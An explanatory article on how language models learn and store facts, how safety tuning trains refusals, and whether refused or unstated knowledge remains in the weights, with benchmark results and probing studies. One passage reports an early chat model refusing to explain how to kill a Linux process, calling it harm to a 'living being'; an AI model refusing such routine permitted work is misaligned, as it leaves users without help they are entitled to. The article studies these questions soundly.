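# Knowledge Retrieval from Language Models and Whether Safety Tuning Constrains It

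## How language models learn facts and how they are trained to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. It learns these facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the network's billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers call them parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts in the prompt or from a search tool. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, mostly ones where a good answer could help somebody do harm. It is disputed whether this training makes some of the facts inaccessible or only changes what the model writes when someone asks for them.

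### Predicting text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so about 0.69 if the model gave the word an even chance and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. For a whole text the penalties add up to a loss,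 which *PretrainRL* (2026) writes in the standard form:

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and θ denotes the model's weights. Pretraining lowers the average of this loss over the whole training text.

Language models learn facts because some tokens are very hard to predict without them, even though no term in the formula refers to facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies containing sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model can use grammar to predict that a place name comes after "native of", and general statistics to predict which cities are common. To do any better, it has to store information about this particular person in its weights.

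Zucchet and colleagues built their experiment on that gap. Each invented person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a university. A model that had learned only how common each city or employer is could lower its loss to the entropy of the attribute values, but no further. Any loss below that level means the model has stored something about individuals. The test biographies used phrasings that the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a remembered sentence would not help. A small model with 44 million parameters learned the general statistics very quickly. Its loss then stayed at the entropy level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only afterward did the model begin to attach facts to names.

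As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training text, it also began making confident predictions about people who weren't in it. A fluent, specific answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact.

Learning facts is messier in ordinary pretraining than in experiments with invented biographies. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The model gained and lost facts throughout the run and gained the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, so the facts a finished model contains depend partly on when training stopped.

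### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had learned the fact but differed in the text they produced around it.

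Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token loss as before. Developers then train the model on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers the way those people would, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that doesn't use a reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers now add further reinforcement learning on problems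 with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code.

In the preference stage, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had at the start of the stage. DPO optimises the same objective in a different way. Both methods therefore favour the smallest change that satisfies the preference. This is a reason to suspect that much of the base model survives, although the penalty applies to outputs on the training prompts and does not directly limit changes inside the network.

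Models learn to refuse in these same stages. Developers typically use a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference training to get a model to turn down harmful requests, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). This part of post-training is called safety tuning. Most companies do not publish how much of it they do, but the Allen Institute for AI released the complete training data for its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can count the safety examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning then used about 2.27 million examples, of which roughly 90,000, or 4 per cent, were safety examples. The DPO stage used 200,000 prompts, about 6 per cent of them on safety.

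Olmo 3 scored 65.8 on its developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The prompts in that final round covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. The responses to the safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model, so Olmo 3 learned how to handle harmful requests largely by copying another model.

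A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the size of a dataset is poor evidence of how far into the network its effects go. These proportions therefore do not show that safety tuning is superficial. The stages are also less distinct than their names suggest, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into a late part of base-model training.

According to Raschka, pretraining usually gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Safety tuning does not fit this description well because it is a form of post-training meant to make knowledge harder to get for some requests.

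### Two grounds for refusing

A language model may refuse a request because answering would be harmful (a safety refusal) or because it lacks the knowledge to answer (a knowledge refusal). Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matched examples of both for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, some from a template for asking how to find someone's phone number. A well-trained model should give a knowledge refusal if that person does not exist and a safety refusal if the number is a real person's private one, though the two replies can look almost the same.

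Some refusals come from outside the model. Lambert points out that chat products often run separate filters that can intercept a prompt or a response. A refusal from one of these filters gives the user no information about the model's weights.

Researchers who want to tell refusals apart have therefore looked inside the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands long, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Later layers use the output of earlier ones and draw in information from other tokens in the text. The model then uses the last hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

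A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The points for one kind of text often lie to one side of the points for another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states at a chosen layer for true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and for false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then subtracted the false average from the true one to get a direction that runs from false to true. Doing the same with harmful and harmless requests gives a refusal direction.

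A probe serves a similar purpose. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. A classifier with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training examples can fit almost any set of labels, so Son and colleagues compared their probes with others trained on shuffled labels. Even a sound probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it to choose its next word.

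Son and colleagues applied both tools to 213 sets of four prompts. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal, and a near-identical version of each that a model should answer. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed one direction for safety refusals and another for knowledge refusals, then measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, it was between 0.70 and 0.79. That is a lot of overlap, since two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0.

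The overlap was uneven, though. A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, not far above chance. The paper's interpretation is that the network first selects refusal and then determines the reason in later layers. The study kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so borderline requests may give different results.

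### Three causes of a missing answer

If someone asks a model for a real person's private phone number and the model replies that it cannot provide it, three things could be true of the number.

It may be absent. Perhaps it never appeared in the pretraining text, or appeared too seldom for the weights to retain it.

A language model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish encoding a fact from recalling it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where it learned it. It recalls the fact if it can also produce it when the question is worded differently or asked from another direction. In their example, a model may be able to say that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig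 at the Boardwalk.

Or the number may be present and within reach, and safety tuning has made a refusal likelier than the answer.

The reply would be the same in all three cases, and its wording is little help in telling them apart because the model learned that wording in post-training. More than one cause can also apply at once. A model with thorough safety tuning will decline to give a private number whether or not its weights contain one, so a safety refusal is not even weak evidence that they do. The internal measurements of Son and colleagues help to show why a model refused, but not whether its weights contain the number.

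Most existing tests of knowledge do not cover the third case. Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it fails to recall by supplying the original context and checking whether the model completes it. But they used facts from Wikipedia, and their scoring excludes replies in which the model did not attempt an answer, which is reasonable for their purpose but removes the replies at issue here.

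Models sometimes withhold facts they have learned, and the clearest examples are mistaken refusals. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asked an early chat model how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way of stopping a program. The model refused, saying it should not help to harm processes "or any other living being", but later in the same reply it listed the kill command among the tools the user might try. Anyone can confirm that the model had learned this fact, because the fact is harmless and appears in the reply. This is harder to check with dangerous material, because an outsider may not know the right answer, and a model that does respond may be making the answer up, as the models of Zucchet and colleagues did for people who were not in their training data.

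Researchers disagree about what safety tuning does to facts a model has already learned. One view is that its effect is shallow, which Qi and colleagues define as changing the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response. This view is closely related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. A second view is that safety tuning can have a deeper effect, so that a model returns to refusing even after it has started to give a harmful response. A third view is that a fact is inaccessible only if it is missing from the weights. Developers would then have to remove it from the finished model by further training (unlearning) or keep it out of the pretraining text (data filtering).

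## Can a language model be used as a database of facts?

People who speak of facts "in" a language model are comparing it to a database. Taken literally, the comparison means that the model can replace a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A user queries a knowledge base by leaving a slot open, as in (Dante, born-in, X).

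Knowledge bases take a lot of work to build. Somebody must decide which relations to include. If the facts come from text, software must also find the names, work out what each pronoun refers to, match each name to the right person or place, and identify how they are related. These steps often need hand-labelled examples, and a mistake in one carries over into the next. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) proposed instead asking a pretrained language model to complete sentences such as "Dante was born in …". The model learns from unlabelled text, and nobody has to list the relations. Users can ask about anything they can put into a sentence, and adding facts only takes more text.

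### The LAMA test

Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to measure how many facts models had already picked up. Under their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the blank in a sentence that states it. The largest part of the test used 34,039 facts about 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base maintained by volunteers. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the object, which had to be a single token. Precision at one is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first, and precision at ten is the share for which it ranks the right word in the top ten.

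The best of the six models was BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 with 340 million parameters. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas the models described so far only continue a text. It ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of the Wikidata facts. A conventional extraction program scored 33.8 per cent, but the researchers gave it sentences that stated the facts and helped it match the names. On a separate set of 305 general questions, BERT-large had the right answer among its top ten guesses 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for DrQA, a supervised system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer. The gap was much wider when only the first guess counted, with BERT-large at 17.4 per cent and DrQA at 37.5 per cent.

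The average for the Wikidata facts hides a large difference between kinds of relation. Petroni and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation:

| Kind of relation | Example | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | diplomatic relations | 22.0% | 24.3% |

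Guessing the most common answer almost never works for capitals, so BERT-large must have stored something about individual countries and cities. On many-to-many relations, it did only slightly better than this kind of guessing. The good result on capitals also rests on only two relations and 937 facts. Petroni and colleagues noted that even when BERT answers correctly, it might have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to appear together.

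The current version of the proposal is far more ambitious. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a general knowledge base that its developers extracted entirely from a language model. Users can browse it or query it in plain language or in SPARQL, a standard query language for knowledge bases. *The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich et al., 2026) reports that an earlier version of the project extracted 105 million relations from GPT-4o mini.

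### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

LAMA measures only what comes out of a model. If a model is a store of facts, something in its weights should work like one, and the best-known candidate is the feed-forward layer. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token's hidden state separately, and these parts contain about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for a feed-forward layer is almost the same as the formula for a lookup in a memory:

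FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the hidden state, K and V are two tables of weights, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. (The formula leaves out some constant terms.) Each row of K is a key, kᵢ, and the matching row of V is a value, vᵢ. Written out row by row, the formula becomes:

FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The layer compares the hidden state with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well.

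Suppose a toy layer has three memories and hidden states of two numbers. The model has read "we stayed for a", and the hidden state is x = (2, 1). The first key, (1, 0), responds to phrases about duration that end in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely. The second key, (0, 1), responds to text about holidays, and its value makes "week" more likely. The third key is (−1, 0). Multiplying x by the keys gives 2, 1 and −2, and f turns the −2 into 0. The output is 2v₁ + v₂, which pushes the prediction toward "while" and, half as strongly, toward "week".

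Geva and colleagues looked for such keys in a real model with 16 layers and 4,096 memories in each. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often just shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a subject, such as television shows.

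The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that actually followed in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched in the lower layers and matched at most 3.5 per cent of the time in the upper layers, though this was far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory.

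The process does resemble a lookup, but usually no single entry contains the answer. The patterns the students found were also patterns in text, such as a sentence ending in "press", and few were facts of the kind that LAMA tests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this account, giving the same formula and describing knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it. To connect a particular fact with particular layers, researchers need other methods, such as causal tracing, in which they alter hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

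### Wording, negation and obscure facts

The first objection to treating a model as a database is that its answers depend on how the question is worded. Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for certain relations, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on the knowledge in a model. They compared this to a knowledge base with a relation named "works-for", which fails a user who queries "is-working-for". The comparison is fair for scoring, but a knowledge base returns nothing for a relation name it doesn't contain, while BERT returns a ranked list of words for any template.

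*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) reports that other researchers later raised the LAMA score to 48.6 per cent by training their templates on example facts. It also cites a result in which a network with random weights, which contains no facts, reached 21 per cent after fine-tuning on such examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the examples rather than from facts stored in the model, which would make it weaker support for the lower-bound argument.

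Small changes of wording can also show how a model reached a correct answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added words like "not" to the LAMA sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. Across the many-to-one Wikidata relations, its first choice was the same for the plain and the negated sentence in 45 per cent of cases.

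In a second test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can …", the model answered "talk". Precision on the many-to-one relations fell from 100 per cent to about 40 when the misleading word was a wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly, and to about 78 when the word was random. Kassner and Schütze suspected that a single word could change BERT's answer because the model was matching the sentence to similar ones in its training text and recent context.

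Kassner and Schütze then trained a new BERT model on an invented corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The model memorised the sentences but scored only 0.2 on new ones. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it was right every time. Further training could therefore teach negation, and current assistants correctly handle negated prompts such as "Birds cannot ...". The tests remain a useful warning about method, because anyone using only the plain LAMA sentence would have concluded that BERT knew that birds fly.

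Kalo and Fichtel mainly criticised LAMA for having easy questions. Restricting answers to one token in a shared vocabulary favours countries, big cities and other common names. Their test, KAMEL, covers 234 Wikidata relations and allows long names, numbers and several correct answers. It scores models by F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it gives). If someone speaks five languages and a model lists four, three of which are correct, precision is 75 per cent, recall is 60 per cent and F1 is about 67 per cent.

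The best model tested, Meta's OPT-13b, scored 52.9 per cent on LAMA and 17.6 per cent on KAMEL. Much of the drop remained even without KAMEL's new relations, as its KAMEL score was only 24.0 per cent on the 40 relations that both tests cover. Picking the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 9.7 per cent. OPT-13b did best on animal breeds, at 93 per cent, because most of the animals were racehorses and nearly all of those were Thoroughbreds. It scored zero on dates of birth, where its answers were plausible years but on average 59 years off.

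Kalo and Fichtel chose facts for KAMEL that appear in Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen them. When a model gets one of these facts wrong, KAMEL can't show whether the model failed to encode it or encoded it but failed to recall it, a distinction Calderon and colleagues draw. KAMEL probably also underrates models on questions with several answers, since most of the worked examples in the prompt had only one.

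### Closed-book accuracy in 2026

OPT-13b is a weak model by present standards, and accuracy has risen steeply since 2022. The clearest current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test developed for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models must answer without documents or search tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place.

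When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67 per cent on the original questions. In October 2026 the company issued a revised version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, at 79 per cent. Scores also rose quickly on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 per cent for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

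Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for the models of 2025 and useful in well-paid work, so these percentages don't measure the share of all facts that a model can supply. A high score is little evidence that a model can answer questions about the small municipalities and obscure birth dates in KAMEL. Even so, it would be wrong to cite the 2022 results as evidence that few facts can be retrieved from language models.

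How the models handle questions they don't answer correctly matters just as much to anyone who wants a database. Artificial Analysis calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to about 9 per cent. So when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

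Artificial Analysis reports that tendency as a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is next at 8 per cent. A model can get a low rate by often declining to answer, so the rate measures caution and has to be read together with accuracy.

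### What a database guarantees

A model could answer 99 per cent of questions correctly and still lack several properties that people expect of a database, such as returning the same fact however the question is asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this property in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* by following two Olmo models through training. They used 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, and six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If a model has a single store of facts, once it can produce a fact in one format, it should produce it in every other format it has learned to handle. In about half of the cases (47.9 per cent for the smaller model and 50.3 per cent for the larger), the models could not do so by the expected point in training.

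The researchers counted a model as able to handle a format if it reliably answered a quarter of the facts in that format. This threshold is low, so some of the failures may reflect difficulty with multiple choice more than separate storage. They therefore also looked inside four models for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, switching off such a group in a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy in the group's own format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. The search procedure rewarded separation, so this result shows that separate components exist but does not rule out shared ones. Elhelo and colleagues found more overlap for multiple choice than for formats in which the model has to write the answer.

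A database also returns every matching entry. When asked for the 16 states of Germany, Google's Gemma-3 12B usually lists them all in alphabetical order. But when Schrader and colleagues started the list with nine random states and had the model finish it, it tended to leave out Bremen. They found the same pattern across 37 lists, including Bond films, amino acids and popes, and in several families of models. Lists were most complete when the researchers supplied the first item in the usual order and least complete when they supplied a shuffled selection. Because the model could produce the missing items in the usual order, they must have been in its weights, so one incomplete list is poor evidence that a fact is absent.

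A database with no entry for Dante's birthplace returns nothing every time it is queried, but how often a language model declines to answer depends on the model and its instructions, so a missing answer doesn't mean the same thing in both. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the test's 1,000 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 per cent. The questions covered ordinary subjects such as politics and sport, so these were knowledge refusals. When Epoch AI added an instruction that encouraged guessing, the average refusal rate across the models it retested fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, though many of the extra answers may have been wrong.

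Databases have a schema, a fixed list of relations with an identifier for each person or thing, so two people with the same name have separate entries. A language model has only names, so Kalo and Fichtel had to accept "USA" and other variants as correct answers for the United States, and *GPTKB 2.0* had to work out which names referred to the same thing before its knowledge base was usable. That knowledge base has a schema and gives consistent answers to queries, but the model it came from has gained neither. Any false statements extracted from the model are now entries too.

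A well-kept knowledge base also records where each entry came from. Pretraining adjusts the same weights on billions of passages and does not record which passage a fact came from. A model can write a reference when asked, but it does so by predicting tokens, and the reference may also be wrong.

The last difference is that a database administrator can delete an entry and confirm that it is gone. A language model stores a fact across many weights that also serve other purposes, and Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one question format may leave the fact available in others. Administrators can also keep an entry but deny some users access to it, using a rule that is separate from the data. Developers can do something similar with a filter outside the model, but safety tuning doesn't keep this separation because it changes the weights that hold the facts.

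## Facts a model holds but does not state

Language models often fail to give facts that their weights contain, even harmless ones such as who wrote a book or which company built a bus. This matters for judging safety tuning, because a missing answer to a dangerous question might be an ordinary failure of this kind and not an effect of the tuning. To count such failures, researchers must show that a model has a fact even though its answer is wrong. They do this either by examining the model's internals or by changing the text around the question.

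### Ranking rival answers

Most tests of knowledge, including LAMA, mark a single answer right or wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) argues that one answer is a poor guide to what a model knows. The answer can change with the wording of the question and with the method of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, sometimes produces a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to a correct answer as a whole.

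Their definition uses many answers instead. For a given question, they collect the correct answers in all their forms and a set of plausible wrong ones, then pair every correct answer with every wrong one. A scoring function, S, is any method that uses the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge of a question q is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

K(q; S) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

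The score for a fact is the average of K over all phrasings of the question. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, relative to S, if every pair is in the right order for every phrasing.

An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gets a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be chance.

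Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the candidates are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | Model's probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |
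| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model assigns each correct answer a higher probability than Melbourne or Perth but a lower one than Sydney, so K is 4/6. The probe scores both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so its K is 6/6. If no other external function did better than 4/6, this would count as hidden knowledge, with a relative gap of 50 per cent (2/6 divided by 4/6). When asked the question, the model would still output "Sydney" half the time.

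### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to the assistant versions of three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each question has one clear answer, and guessing rarely works because there are so many candidates. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more from its probabilities. The samples did not include the dataset's correct answer for 64 per cent of questions, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its work and estimated its accuracy at above 99 per cent.

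The researchers tried three external functions. Two used the model's probability of writing the answer, one adjusted for the answer's length and one not. The third showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured how strongly the model favoured "correct" over "incorrect". The internal function was a probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The researchers removed facts that overlapped with the test and chose questions that the model had answered correctly. If they had used questions it couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew anything about the subject, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

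The probe beat every external function for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external function was always the one that asked the model to judge a proposed answer, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2 per cent under a stricter count, which included only questions where no form of the correct answer appeared and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 per cent. Repeatedly asking the model would be a very slow way to obtain these answers.

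One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" about 0.01, and "Volvo Buses", the dataset's answer, almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The raw probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, Gemma's judgments of proposed answers did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

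The probe's margins were thin, however. It scored "Volvo" at 0.080, "BMW Group" at 0.065 and "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, so a yes-or-no test based on these scores would have rejected every candidate. K counts a pair as right however small the difference between the two scores. A perfect K therefore shows that the order is right, but not that there is a confident answer somewhere in the network.

Hidden knowledge also covered only a minority of the facts. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of questions correctly, and selecting the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers made sure that the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe scored it highest for 32 per cent of questions. For the other two-thirds, the probe results provide no evidence that the model could identify the correct answer.

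### Does the probe read knowledge or add it?

Some of the probe's success may come from its labelled examples. Removing overlapping facts stops it from memorising the test answers, and comparing answers to the same question stops it from scoring well just because some questions are easy. But it could still learn what a correct answer tends to look like. Gekhman and colleagues compared it only with functions based on the model's token probabilities, so their results don't show how well a classifier given only the text would do.

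Studies that compare hidden states with visible text as predictors of correctness often find that hidden states add little. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments and predicted which were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did at least as well as probes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best text-based method, and made them 2.5 points worse for obscure facts. Hidden states helped more in predicting whether a model would decline a question or make up an answer, with a gain of 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that declining is the model's own decision, so the network must represent it somewhere,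 whereas correctness depends on the world.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard evaluations, probes that read the model's own hidden states did no better than probes that read another model's. They suspected this was because models tend to get the same questions right, which could mask any information found only in a model's own hidden states.

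A probe can also fail on material unlike what it was trained on. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is true, but their classifiers carried over only between tasks that needed similar skills. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. They found that one kind of false answer produced hidden states that largely overlapped with those of true answers.

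These results are good reasons to doubt that a probe detects truth in general. They apply less directly to *Inside-Out*, because its probe had to rank rival answers to one question, while most of these results concern judging whether answers to many different questions are right.

Villuri and colleagues also challenge the idea of hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time and so scored 50 per cent. They then measured the chance that a random valid conclusion would score above a random invalid one. This was 0.96 using a probe of the model's internal state and 0.89 using only the difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no". The output scores therefore ranked the conclusions fairly well, but the model's bias towards "yes" was so strong that the ranking never affected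 its answer. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The probe's advantage over the output scores was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

They infer that most so-called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. The evidence is strong for their logic task, but it doesn't transfer easily to the facts in *Inside-Out*. A constant preference for "yes" raises the score of every answer without changing their order, so it can't lower K. One of the external functions in *Inside-Out* ranked answers by the model's preference for "correct" over "incorrect", and the probe still outperformed it in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Recalling a fact, such as who made a bus, may differ from checking an argument whose premises are all in the prompt.

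The definition requires an internal function to beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external functions. The gap they found could shrink if someone found a better one. They also used a single phrasing of each question because they had so many answers to sample and mark. The gap is good evidence that these three models had more factual information than their usual outputs revealed, but weaker evidence of how much more.

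### Encoded but not recalled

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, which most companies don't provide. Calderon and colleagues therefore defined encoding and knowing by what a model writes in different contexts. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

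Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model gets the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing name. Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, with one question in each pair worded much like Wikipedia and the other worded more conversationally. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

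Each model answered every question eight times and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers then applied two different standards:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions with the passage.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four of the questions without it.

The researchers tested encoding with thinking switched off, so the model wrote no intermediate text before its answer. They tested knowledge with thinking both on and off.

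They ran 13 models. The results for five of them, as percentages of all facts, were:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

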